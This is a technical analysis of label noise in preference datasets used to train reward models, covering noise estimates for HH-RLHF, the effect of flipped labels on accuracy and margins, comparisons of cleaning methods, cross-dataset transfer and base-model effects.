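For HH-RLHF alone, estimates of the share of wrong labels range from 15% to 44%. Much of the spread comes from whether the judges had to pick a better answer when both were about equally good. The three language models that had to pick disputed roughly twice as many labels as Gemini, which could leave the original label unchanged in close cases. Many of the disputed labels are therefore probably close calls that a careful judge would have no reason to reverse.

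Gemini's instructions ranked harmlessness above helpfulness, but part of HH-RLHF is about helpfulness. An annotator looking for the more helpful answer could reasonably have chosen one that Gemini marked wrong. A noise rate for this dataset therefore means little unless it comes with who judged the labels and by what standard.

### What wrong labels do to a test score

Suppose a reward model's true accuracy is a, and somebody flips a random share p of the test labels. The model matches a label if both are right, which happens with probability a(1 − p), or if both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)p. The two add up to

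measured accuracy = p + a(1 − 2p)

If 20% of the labels are wrong, a model that improves from 80% to 90% accuracy appears to improve from 68% to 74%. If 39% are wrong, the Cleanlab figure for HH-RLHF, the same model appears to improve by only about two points, from 56.6% to 58.8%.

Small gains are also harder to distinguish from chance. The formula multiplies every gain by 1 − 2p, so detecting one with the same confidence takes about 1 / (1 − 2p)² times as many test pairs, which is 2.8 times as many for p = 0.2 and 21 times for p = 0.39.

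The formula also limits scores to 1 − p, which is what a perfect model would get. If 39% of the HH-RLHF test labels were random flips, no model could be expected to score above 61%. But a language model that Song and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF preferences matched 68.45% of the test labels, so at most about 31.5% of the labels can be random flips.

Below that limit, the model's estimated accuracy depends heavily on the assumed noise rate. If no labels are wrong, its true accuracy is 68%. If Gemini's 18.4% figure is right and the mistakes are random, it is 79%. If 30% of labels were flipped at random, it would be 96%, with almost no room for improvement.

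#### When the mistakes follow a pattern

Real mistakes are unlikely to be entirely random. Song and colleagues suggest that HelpSteer2's raters favoured fluent, well-formatted answers even when the contents were invented. Let r be a model's true accuracy on correctly labelled pairs and w its true accuracy on mislabelled ones. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − p)r + p(1 − w)

A reward model scores higher on a test when it makes the same mistakes as the annotators. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong because annotators chose a longer but worse answer. One model shares this preference for length and chooses the worse answer in all of these pairs, but the better answer in every other pair. Its true accuracy is 80%, but it scores 100%. A second model chooses the worse answer in only half of the mislabelled pairs and is right in all the others. Its true accuracy and its score are both 90%, so the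 test ranks it below the first model even though it is more accurate.

The audit offers a small check on whether this happens in HH-RLHF. Gemini flagged the chosen and rejected answers as reversed in 142 test pairs. The model trained on HH-RLHF matched Gemini's corrected labels on 69% of them, almost the same as its accuracy on the whole test. For this model, the mistakes Gemini found acted much like random flips. They were also too few to change its overall score much, which rose only from 68.45% to 69.18% when the researchers corrected or removed all 191 errors.

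With only 142 pairs, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. The check also covers only mistakes a language model can detect. If Gemini shares the annotators' bias toward long or polished answers, it will have accepted the labels that inflate scores the most.

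## How much does label noise change a reward model, and does cleaning help?

Random mistakes in the training labels can halve the gaps between a reward model's scores while barely changing its accuracy. The Bradley–Terry formula explains why. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability q, and someone then swaps a random share p of the labels. The label now favours A with probability

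q′ = p + (1 − 2p)q

If q is 0.9 and p is 0.2, q′ is 0.74. The swaps reduce the difference between the scores that best fit the labels from log(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20, to log(0.74 / 0.26), or 1.05. A still has the higher score, so pairwise accuracy stays the same. With unlimited data, randomly swapping any share of the labels below half would not reduce accuracy. Real datasets are limited, and noise makes it harder to tell which answer should score higher, especially when the two are close.

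### Swapping labels in HH-RLHF

Wu tested this by swapping up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs and leaving the test labels alone. The two base models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion. The margin is the average amount by which the chosen answer outscores the rejected one. It halved when about 16.3% of labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy fell much more slowly:

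| Labels swapped | Drop in accuracy (points) | Test pairs on which the model's preference reversed | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | – | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% | 0.15 |

The formula predicts that the margin for a pair with q = 0.9 will halve when 19% of labels are swapped, close to DeBERTa's figure. It does not predict a halving point above 25% for any pair, so label frequencies alone don't explain Gemma's scores. The swaps also added to existing errors in HH-RLHF, which Wu puts at 10% to 15% of labels. If that estimate is right, about a quarter of all labels were wrong by the time DeBERTa's margin had halved.

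The drop in accuracy understates how much label noise changes a reward model. With 10% of labels swapped, the model's preference reversed on 11% of test pairs, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The swaps did not cause all of these reversals, since two models trained on clean labels from different random starts would also disagree on some pairs.

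The drops are also larger than they look, because guessing alone gives 50%. DeBERTa started only about 17 points above that, so a loss of 4.5 points is about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Mistakes in the test labels also make the measured drop smaller than the true one. If 18.4% of the labels are random errors, as Gemini's audit suggested, the true loss would be about 7 points.

Whether a smaller margin is a problem depends on how a developer uses the scores. Best-of-N uses only their order, so halving every score would not change which response it picks. In reinforcement learning, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty. A smaller margin can even be an improvement. Shen and colleagues' reward model was too confident when trained on UltraFeedback's original labels. Flipping 30% of the labels reduced its calibration error, the mismatch between its predicted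 probabilities and its actual success rate, from 0.183 to 0.086.

Wu also ran a best-of-N test with 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, using the model trained on unswapped labels to score the winners. Its score for them rose by 0.335 when it also picked them, and the gain shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, reaching zero at 50%. This test counts any departure from that model's preferences as a loss, including departures from its mistakes. At 50%, accuracy alone reveals the problem because it falls to the level of guessing. Accuracy could mislead a developer only when 10% or 20% of labels are swapped.

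Two tests work better in these cases. A statistical comparison with five models per noise level detected swapped labels even when only 10% were swapped. Comparing a single model with one trained on clean labels detected 10% swapped labels about two thirds of the time and 20% every time. Both tests require a model trained on labels known to be clean, which developers seldom have.

### Why length matters more when labels are noisy

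As the share of swapped labels rose from 0% to 30%, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. At 50% it fell to 0.15, because the scores had become almost equal. Wu describes a rise to 0.39 at 50%, but that figure is a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, while the others are ordinary correlations.

Random label swaps weaken the label's links to length and to quality by the same factor. Length probably gains influence relative to quality because it is easier to learn. A network can learn a rule about length from relatively few examples but needs more to learn subtler signs of quality, so noise obscures those signs first. If so, a noisy dataset makes a reward model less robust to padding even when the noise is unrelated to length.

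This explanation doesn't cover the result at 50% noise, where the labels are random and contain no preference for length. The model's tendency to rank answers by length must then come from the base model or the training process, and so may some of a dataset's apparent length bias. The correlations also pool all 17,104 test answers, so they partly reflect differences between prompts.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues mention a similar pattern from their early experiments. When they mixed pairs with opposite preferences, reward models tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. They describe the finding as under-studied and give no figures.

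### Noise that falls on particular pairs

Real annotators probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so Wu also swapped 30% of the labels selectively. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal intact, while swapping them on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. For DeBERTa, swapping the smallest-margin labels reversed 40% of the model's preferences, almost as many as replacing all the labels with random ones.

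The result is surprising because a wrong label on a clear-cut pair contradicts the model more strongly and produces a larger gradient. Wu argues that close pairs supply most of what a reward model learns. Close pairs may also share features, so that reversing all of them teaches the model a consistent wrong rule instead of adding noise that averages out. Either way, even if training on a dataset still works after 30% of its labels are swapped at random, it may not work when 30% are real mistakes.

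### The same noise in four datasets

In an earlier comparison from 2024, Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model kept 95% of its peak accuracy on LMArena votes, 93% on UltraFeedback, 85% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 79% on HH-RLHF. They call all four datasets extremely noise invariant, but the share of peak accuracy kept overstates robustness because guessing is right 50% of the time. If peak accuracy on HH-RLHF was 70%, keeping 79% of it would mean an accuracy of about 55%.

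Tolerance of label noise depends on the base model as well as the dataset. For the chat version of the same Llama model, all four shares lay between 91% and 94%, and the datasets ranked in a different order. Meta had already trained that version on part of HH-RLHF, which may explain its high share on that dataset.

As noise increased, the models' probabilities moved towards 0.5, fastest for HH-RLHF and LMArena. Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF was noisier to begin with. The study also found that more data did not make up for unsuitable data. On RewardBench, training on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Selecting pairs with more dissimilar answers helped the smallest model, which has 350 million parameters, but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

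Wu also measured the effects on margin and length, and found that the choice of swapped pairs matters. Neither study can show what removing a dataset's existing mistakes would do, because both only add new ones.

### Thirteen ways to clean a dataset

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) uses a benchmark called PrefCleanBench to compare 13 cleaning methods on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. Some methods use GPT-4o to judge which answer is better. Others use reward models, either eight trained on the dataset being cleaned or six public ones that vote. A third group ignores the labels or uses them only indirectly, for instance by keeping the prompts that cover the most topics and tasks. Most methods come in two versions, one that removes suspect pairs and one that flips their labels.

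Yeh and Li judged the results by training Llama 3 8B on each cleaned dataset with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They then scored its answers with URM, a held-out reward model. The table gives the average score before and after cleaning by the committee's majority vote, and the number of cleaning methods that scored higher than no cleaning.

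| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect pairs flipped | Methods that beat no cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 8 of 13 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 3 of 13 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6 of 13 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5 of 13 |

Removal by majority vote was the only method that raised the score on every dataset. Overall, cleaning helped in 22 of 52 cases. This count overstates the benefit, because for several methods the researchers tried four removal rates and reported the best.

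The results look more favourable on a second measure, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged that the cleaned model's answer beat or tied with the uncleaned model's. All 13 methods scored above 50% on UltraFeedback, but because ties count as successes, a method that changed nothing would also score above 50% if any comparisons ended in a tie.

The benefit depended on the dataset. Removal by majority vote raised the score for all five base models on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but for only three on UltraFeedback and two on HelpSteer2. Cleaning methods developed on HH-RLHF may therefore look more useful than they would elsewhere.

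Removing suspect pairs scored higher than flipping their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons. Yeh and Li read 50 pairs that the committee had flagged in HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings or requests for product descriptions with no product details. Both answers to such a prompt tend to be generic or invented, and flipping the label doesn't make either of them good. Keeping only the 6,000 most complex prompts, without checking any labels, also beat no cleaning on three datasets, though by only 0.01 on HelpSteer2. Part of the gain from label cleaning may therefore come from better prompts.

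These results concern language models rather than reward models. The researchers trained each language model to imitate the chosen answers before DPO, so flipping a label made it imitate an answer that annotators had rejected. A reward model does not go through that step, so a wrong flip might harm it less.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Developers can also leave the data alone and change the training loss. One variant of DPO, called rDPO, assumes that a random share ε of the labels is wrong and uses

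adjusted loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the given label − ε × loss with the label swapped] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random labeling mistakes, the corrected loss equals the loss on the correct labels. This guarantee requires knowing the mistake rate, ε, and it assumes that mistakes are random, which may not be true of real ones.

Yeh and Li tested rDPO on the four datasets with only their natural noise. Without cleaning, it scored lower than ordinary DPO on all of them, for example 4.24 against 6.00 on HH-RLHF. Removing suspect pairs by majority vote raised rDPO's score on every dataset, so cleaning was still useful with the adjusted loss. A different setting for ε might have worked better, but with natural noise nobody knows the right value.

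### Training on a cleaned HH-RLHF

The audit by Song and colleagues offers a more controlled test of cleaning, because the changes to the data are small and specific. They trained the same Qwen model by DPO on four versions of HH-RLHF:

- all 160,490 usable pairs
- the same set without 3,830 pairs whose labels Gemini had judged wrong
- the set without all 8,344 pairs that the flagging method found suspicious, with no check by Gemini
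- the set with 2,890 labels flipped and 974 pairs deleted because neither label in a comparison was right

They measured accuracy with the model's implicit reward, which is higher for answers that training made more likely. The test pairs came in several versions.

| Test set | Pairs | Uncleaned | Errors deleted | All suspects deleted | Errors flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 8,535 | 68.45% | 68.76% | 68.79% | 68.96% |
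| Errors removed | 8,344 | 69.19% | 69.53% | 69.67% | 69.76% |
| Errors repaired | 8,486 | 69.18% | 69.57% | 69.71% | 69.77% |
| Repaired pairs only | 142 | 69.01% | 71.83% | 72.54% | 70.42% |
| Repaired pairs confirmed by two or more judges | 97 | 76.29% | 75.26% | 79.38% | 77.32% |

The best gain on the original labels is 0.51 points, or about 44 pairs, and it came from training on the flipped version. A second training run on that version scored 68.55%, 0.10 points above the uncleaned model. The second run used an earlier version of the training software, but a 0.41-point difference between two runs on the same data makes a gain of 0.51 points hard to trust.

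To check this, Song and colleagues started from one partly trained model and continued training it five times on the flipped data and five times on the uncleaned data. On the test set with repaired labels, the runs on flipped data scored higher by an average of 0.15 points. Their margin was also higher by 0.038, or 6%, and this difference was more consistent. On the 142 repaired pairs, all five runs on flipped data beat all five on uncleaned data, by an average of 3.6 points, or about five pairs. The two groups differed only in the last fifth of training, so these figures probably understate the effect of cleaning the whole dataset.

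One reason for the small gains is that the model mostly did not fit the wrong labels. After training on all the data, its implicit reward agreed with 71% of clean training labels but only 41% of those Gemini had judged wrong. In most of those cases, it had learned from the other pairs to prefer the answer the annotator had rejected. Early in training, 57% of the suspected errors pulled against the direction the model later moved, compared with 37% of clean pairs. Another reason is that the suspected errors made up only 2.4% of the dataset.

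### How much human checking helps

*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports much larger gains from more extensive cleaning. Liu and colleagues trained a new reward model at each stage of expanding their Skywork-80K seed set into an early version of SynPref-40M. A model trained with 12 million additional unchecked pairs did no better than the one trained on the seed set. With cleaning, the average benchmark score kept rising as the data grew.

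In one experiment, human annotators checked pairs under three sets of conditions. The model trained on the seed data scored 71.0.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and detailed rules | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The annotators worked on a different subset of pairs for each condition so that they wouldn't remember earlier answers. Models trained on these subsets before cleaning differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 points could be due to the choice of pairs. The gain of 3.2 points is too large to be explained that way, but it came from people working with AI tools. When language models did the checking alone, the gain was 0.1 points.

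Whether flipping labels helped also depended on human-checked examples. Language models guided by these examples judged pairs over eight rounds. Removing the pairs they rejected then gave a score of 79.0, and putting those pairs back with flipped labels raised it to 83.0. Without the examples, removal gave 74.2 and flipping 74.5, and flipping had lowered the score in most earlier rounds.

This seems to conflict with PrefCleanBench, in which flipping labels usually did harm, but another result from Liu and colleagues suggests an explanation. When they asked people to judge the labels that different reward models would have flipped, people agreed with only 57% of the flips by one of the older Skywork models and 61% of those by another. At 60% agreement, every 100 flips correct 60 labels and spoil 40. People agreed with 92% of the flips by the new method, which combines two reward models built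 with human-checked data.

### Cleaning with a model trained on related data

A reward model used to clean a dataset may have been trained on that dataset or related ones, and can then flag correct labels as errors because they conflict with its biases. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs and the shorter one in 40, and all the labels are right. A cleaner that overrates length flags 20 of the 40 pairs in which the shorter answer won. Removing them raises the share of pairs won by the longer answer from 60% to 75%, and flipping them raises it to 80%. The labels would then be easier for a newly trained reward model to predict, and the new model's test accuracy would also rise if the same cleaner had processed the test set.

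The risk is most direct in the method that Yeh and Li tested with eight reward models trained on the dataset they were cleaning. It flags the pairs that those models fit worst, which may include correct exceptions to a general pattern, such as a one-word answer that was better. The problem is less obvious with the committee of public models. Its members came from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, where most models share Skywork's data or base models. URM, which scored the final answers, is also a Skywork derivative. Adding models helps little if they make the same mistakes. When Liu and colleagues combined the two older Skywork models, people agreed with 60% of the flips, no more than for the better of the two alone.

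Yeh and Li checked their results with other reward models and with GPT-4o, and report high agreement between GPT-4o and people on 50 prompts from HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4o both to clean some of the datasets and to judge the trained models, but one result counts against GPT-4o simply favoring models trained on data it had cleaned. On HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, it rated models trained on data it had cleaned by removal lower than models trained on data cleaned by the committee.

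Song and colleagues' original test labels offer a partial answer because they came from people. Of the 50 extra pairs that their model got right after training on flipped data, 48 had labels that Gemini had not changed. Deleting all suspicious pairs without consulting Gemini worked about as well, although one copy of a Qwen model had chosen those pairs and another was trained on the rest. No people rechecked the training labels.

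*Skywork-Reward-V2* provides the most direct evidence, since people agreed with 86% of the labels its method kept and 92% of those it flipped. On a separate internal test, one of the resulting reward models agreed with people 81% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. But the method relies on human-checked labels from one small team that followed one set of rules. If the same team judged the results, high agreement shows that the method reproduces that team's standards, which other people may not share. Liu and colleagues also say that they did not rigorously check the flipped pairs as a whole and that these may contain unrepresentative preferences.

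## What happens when a reward model is trained on one dataset and tested on another?

A cleaner dataset is of limited use if a reward model trained on it works only on pairs from the same source. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on each of three heavily reused datasets and tested each model on held-out pairs from all three.

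| Tested on | Trained on HH-RLHF | Trained on Skywork-80K | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 72.2% | 61.9% | 58.1% |
| Skywork-80K | 74.0% | 92.6% | 82.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.1% | 71.7% | 81.1% |

The models averaged 82.0% accuracy on the dataset they had trained on and 69.9% on the other two, a drop of 12.1 points. Guessing gives 50%, so the models lost 38% of their lead over guessing. Each dataset has equal weight in both averages, as a training set and as a test set, so differences in difficulty between the tests cancel out.

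On every test, the model trained on the matching dataset also beat the better of the other two models by a similar margin, between 9.4 and 10.3 points. But accuracy itself depended heavily on the test. The model trained on HH-RLHF scored higher on Skywork-80K than on HH-RLHF.

Label noise probably hides some of the home advantage. On HH-RLHF, the model trained on that dataset led the average model trained elsewhere by 12.2 points. If 18.4% of the test labels are random errors, as Gemini's audit suggested, the lead on correct labels would be 12.2 / (1 − 2 × 0.184), or about 19 points. If the annotators' mistakes follow a pattern, the model trained on HH-RLHF may instead have learned to repeat them, which would inflate its lead.

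On Skywork-80K, the model trained on that dataset leads the average model trained elsewhere by 14.3 points. Some of this lead may come from the stray formatting marker in the rejected answers of magpie_ultra, which supplies about 30% of the pairs. If the Skywork-trained model got all of these pairs right by detecting the marker, and the other models got 78% right, their average on the whole test, the marker would account for 0.30 × 22, or 6.6, points of the lead.

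Transfer also works better in one direction than the other. The model trained on UltraFeedback scored 82.6% on Skywork-80K, while the model trained on Skywork-80K scored 71.7% on UltraFeedback. One likely reason is that ArmoRM, which labelled most of Skywork-80K, was trained on UltraFeedback's labels. A model trained on UltraFeedback would therefore learn many of the preferences reflected in Skywork-80K's labels.

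Reward models that are equally accurate on held-out data from their training dataset can perform very differently on other datasets. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of judge on UltraFeedback, all from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A Bradley–Terry model and generative models, which name the better answer in words, all reached about 73% to 74% accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. They report that on data unlike the training set, their generative models beat Bradley–Terry models by 10% to 45%.

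In the same experiment, the Llama model agreed with 67.75% of UltraFeedback's labels without any training on them, when asked to reason before choosing. Training on the dataset added only about six points, which is a rough estimate of how much the training labels contribute when a model is tested on the same dataset.

### Thirty-nine datasets, seven tests

*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a much larger comparison. Liu and colleagues used the same recipe to train a reward model on each of 39 public datasets and mixtures, and another on all of them together. They tested every model on seven benchmarks: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, PPE Preference (the LMArena votes), PPE Correctness (where one answer is verifiably right), RMB (49 kinds of everyday task) and JudgeBench (hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming).

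Average scores ranged from 44.8 to 69.4, but the top 19 datasets all scored between 66.2 and 69.4. UltraFeedback alone scored 68.8, and Preference 700K, which combines it with seven other sources, scored 68.7. HelpSteer3 scored 68.2 with only about 40,000 pairs.

Differences of a point or two between datasets may mean little. The paper gives two average scores, 65.1 and 67.2, for the same older reward model, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, on the same seven benchmarks. A gap that large could move a dataset from 18th place into the top ten.

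The choice of test changes the ranking far more. Each of the seven benchmarks has a different winner.

| Test | Best dataset | Score on this test | Average over seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Infinity-Preference | 88.1 | 67.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | OLMo 2 preference mix (1B) | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| PPE Preference | LMArena-100k | 69.4 | 61.7 |
| PPE Correctness | UltraInteract | 64.4 | 63.5 |
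| RMB | COIG-P | 74.2 | 68.3 |
| RM-Bench | RLHFlow's 80K set with safety data | 73.5 | 68.9 |
| JudgeBench | Tulu 2.5 preference data | 67.9 | 67.1 |

LMArena-100k has the most lopsided results. It ranked first for predicting the human votes in PPE Preference but 34th of 39 on RM-Bench, with a score of 58.4. A smaller LMArena dataset came second on PPE Preference and 37th on RM-Bench. The votes in PPE Preference come from the same website as both datasets, so their success there is another case of training data helping on a test from the same source.

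The model trained on the harmless and red-team part of HH-RLHF came last overall. It scored 41.9 on human votes, so it usually preferred the answer that voters had rejected. A natural explanation is that its training data conflicts with the tastes of LMArena voters, who tend to dislike refusals. This subset leaves out the pairs about helpfulness, so the result does not describe HH-RLHF as a whole. The HH-RLHF model in Nikulkov's grid scored above 70% on both of the other datasets.

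#### How far the rankings agree

Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on the disagreement between two tests. Rank the n datasets on each test, and let d be the difference between a dataset's two ranks. Then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. LMArena-100k ranks 1st on human votes and 34th on RM-Bench, a difference of 33, which is 1,089 when squared. The squared differences for all 39 datasets add up to 6,198, with tied datasets sharing their average rank. The correlation is therefore 1 − (6 × 6,198) / (39 × (39² − 1)), or 0.37.

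The same calculation gives a correlation of 0.26 between human votes and RewardBench, and 0.62 between RewardBench and RM-Bench, which draw on the same pool of prompts. Leaving out the two LMArena datasets raises the correlation between human votes and RM-Bench to 0.57, so home advantage explains much of their disagreement. The correlation between human votes and RewardBench rises only to 0.38.

Some kinds of data evidently do better on RewardBench than on the other tests. Three Magpie datasets ranked second, third and fourth on RewardBench, but between 16th and 19th overall and between 20th and 22nd on human votes. Skywork-80K consists mostly of Magpie data, so these rankings support the suspicion that its success on RewardBench comes partly from a good match with the test.

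A small change in the training data can shift a reward model's score substantially on one test and barely on another. Two versions of an RLHFlow collection appear, from their names, to differ mainly in whether they include safety data. Training on the version with safety data gave a score of 73.5 on RM-Bench, compared with 64.4 for the other version. On human votes, the scores differed by 0.4 points.

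#### Combining everything

The model trained on all the datasets together averaged 68.9, half a point below the best single mixture. Liu and colleagues conclude that adding more preference pairs does not make reward models better. That conclusion fits the top of the ranking, but only two of the 39 datasets scored higher than the combination, and one tied with it. Combining all the datasets would have been a safe choice on average for a developer who doesn't know which one suits a task.

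The model trained on the combined datasets scored 79.5 on RewardBench, lower than 25 of the models trained on individual datasets. On RMB, it scored 73.7, second only to the model trained on COIG-P. Combining datasets seems to average out their strengths and weaknesses, with the largest sources probably having the most influence.

### What one training recipe leaves unequal

Using the same recipe for every dataset gives small datasets less training. In its development runs, the Skywork team went through the data once and updated the network after every 256 pairs. At those settings, HelpSteer2's 10,000 pairs allow about 39 updates, while a mixture of 700,000 pairs allows more than 2,700. HelpSteer2 came 24th and OffsetBias, a dataset of similar size, came 35th. Both might have done better with more passes through the data. In separate experiments, Malik and colleagues found that a second pass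 sometimes helped, and eight of their 18 best models used one.

To separate the effects of dataset size and content, Shen and colleagues trained reward models on samples of different sizes from each of four datasets. Adding pairs from the same dataset generally raised accuracy on that dataset's own test data, most of all for PKU-SafeRLHF, where each doubling added 2.4 to 4.7 points on average. On RewardBench, extra pairs often brought no improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy. At every sample size, models trained on UltraFeedback scored highest on chat, those trained on HH-RLHF on reasoning, and those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF on safety. A dataset's content therefore seems to matter more than its size for transfer, at least beyond about 10,000 pairs.

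The 39 datasets are less varied than they look because some of them overlap. Seven of the top 12 are preference mixes for the Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 language models. These mixes share many of their sources, and all seven scored between 68.1 and 69.4. Datasets with so much in common would score alike even if the choice between different datasets mattered a great deal, so the narrow range at the top is weak evidence that good datasets are interchangeable.

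The Skywork team, which ran the comparison, also had a stake in it. The team was presenting its own curated collection, and the results for other people's data support its claim that existing datasets are inadequate. The comparison omits Skywork-80K, the team's earlier dataset. A published 8-billion-parameter Skywork model trained on the second version of that dataset averaged 69.1 on the same seven tests, which would have ranked second. Including it would not have weakened the claim about older datasets, but would have shown that the claim also applies to the team's own earlier data.

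The curated collection did far better than any of these. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 85.8 after training on the collection's 26 million pairs. The amount of data alone cannot explain the result, since an early version of the model beat the previous best open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters, after training on about 290,000 curated pairs. But the paper does not name the base model used in the 39-dataset comparison, and changing the base model can shift the average by ten points.

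### How much depends on the base model

Liu and colleagues trained several base models on the same curated data. Those of similar size compare as follows.

| Base model | Average | Human votes | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 66.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.3 | 70.6 | 82.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.8 | 76.9 | 86.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.8 | 77.3 | 92.8 |

The 10.4-point range across base models is more than three times the range among the best 19 datasets, but well below the 24.6-point range across all 39. A developer choosing among reasonable datasets may therefore gain more from changing the base model. Model size does not explain the differences, since a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters averaged 76.3, slightly more than the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion.

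The base model also affects robustness to style. After learning from the same training pairs, the Llama model scored 86.5% on RM-Bench's hard pairs and the Qwen3 model scored 70.1%. A study of only one of these models could have wrongly attributed its score to the dataset alone.

The curated data may also suit Llama models better than others. The team used its own reward models to decide which pairs to keep, and at least one preliminary model was built on Llama-3.1-8B. If the models that selected the data were Llama models, they may have kept pairs that are easy for a Llama model to learn.

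The benefit of better data also seems to vary with the base model. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on the curated collection instead of Skywork-80K raised the average by 16.7 points, from 69.1 to 85.8. A Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters trained on the curated data averaged 74.0, 8.2 points more than another team's reward model built on the same base. These comparisons are not strictly controlled, because the older models also differ in how they were trained.

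#### Two datasets crossed with five base models

Malik and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison for RewardBench 2. They trained five base models on Skywork-80K, on the Tulu 3 preference mix of 270,000 pairs, and on the two combined. Three were successive stages of Tulu 3, and the other two were chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each combination of base model and training data, they reported the best result over several training settings.

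The five base models averaged 64.2 with the Tulu data and 66.6 with the Skywork data. These averages are close because large differences in opposite directions partly cancel out. The table's last column shows the gap between the best and worst base model on the same data, averaged over the two datasets.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Tulu data | Skywork data | Difference between datasets | Gap between base models |
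|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 73.7 | 89.0 | +15.3 | 7.6 |
| Safety | 81.9 | 88.7 | +6.8 | 8.4 |
| Questions with several right answers | 57.6 | 59.9 | +2.3 | 17.6 |
| Following exact instructions | 36.1 | 37.1 | +1.0 | 10.3 |
| Mathematics | 63.2 | 63.0 | −0.2 | 8.3 |
| Spotting factual errors | 72.8 | 61.9 | −10.9 | 4.7 |

The dataset mattered more for staying on topic and for factual errors, and the base model mattered more for the other four skills. The comparison somewhat favours the base models, because the gap between the best and worst of five models tends to be larger than the gap between two datasets. Even so, how much of a reward model's performance comes from its data depends on the skill being measured.

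In mathematics, the effect of the base model depended on the training data. When trained on Skywork data, the Qwen-based model scored 71.6 and two of the Tulu-based models scored 57.9. When trained on Tulu data, all five models scored within three points of each other. Qwen's chat models are strong at mathematics, but that strength carried over to the reward model much more with Skywork data than with Tulu data.

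Training on both the Tulu and Skywork data gave a higher average than training on either alone for all five base models. The gain over the better dataset ranged from 1.5 to 8.8 points. The average fell by half a point when the Skywork team combined everything, but that larger combination included many overlapping datasets and some very poor ones, whereas the Tulu and Skywork data have complementary strengths.

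Most of these researchers work at the Allen Institute for AI, which also made the Tulu data. That data did worse on average than Skywork's with every base model, so self-interest is unlikely to explain the result.

#### What reward models inherit

Reward models can also differ when their base models share the same pretraining. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the combined data, starting from several versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The one built on the raw pretrained version scored 64.9, those built on the three Tulu versions scored between 68.2 and 68.7, and the one built on Meta's own chat version scored 72.8. A reward model evidently keeps some of what its base model learned in earlier chat training. That training often used its own preference data, so preference datasets can influence a reward model through its base model as well as directly.

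Reward models also inherit preferences from their base models. The researchers compared how reward models built on different bases ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did. This held both for models trained on Tulu data and for those trained on Skywork data, so the dataset cannot be the only cause. Training on Tulu data did increase the preference for Tulu answers, so the dataset also had an effect. The experiment did not test whether reward models inherit moral or political values.

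### A mismatch matters more in reinforcement learning

The effect of a mismatch depends on how a developer uses the reward model. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train the same Tulu language model by reinforcement learning, with prompts from the Tulu preference mix. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests of its abilities. The table leaves out three reward models that did badly on every measure.

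| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Language model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, training data included the Tulu mix | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama chat base, training data included the Tulu mix | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced the weakest language models. Training only on Skywork data reduced the average gain from 6.0 points to 3.7, and starting from Meta's chat model reduced it to 1.5. The mismatched groups contain only two and three models, so these averages are rough, but the gains do not overlap between groups.

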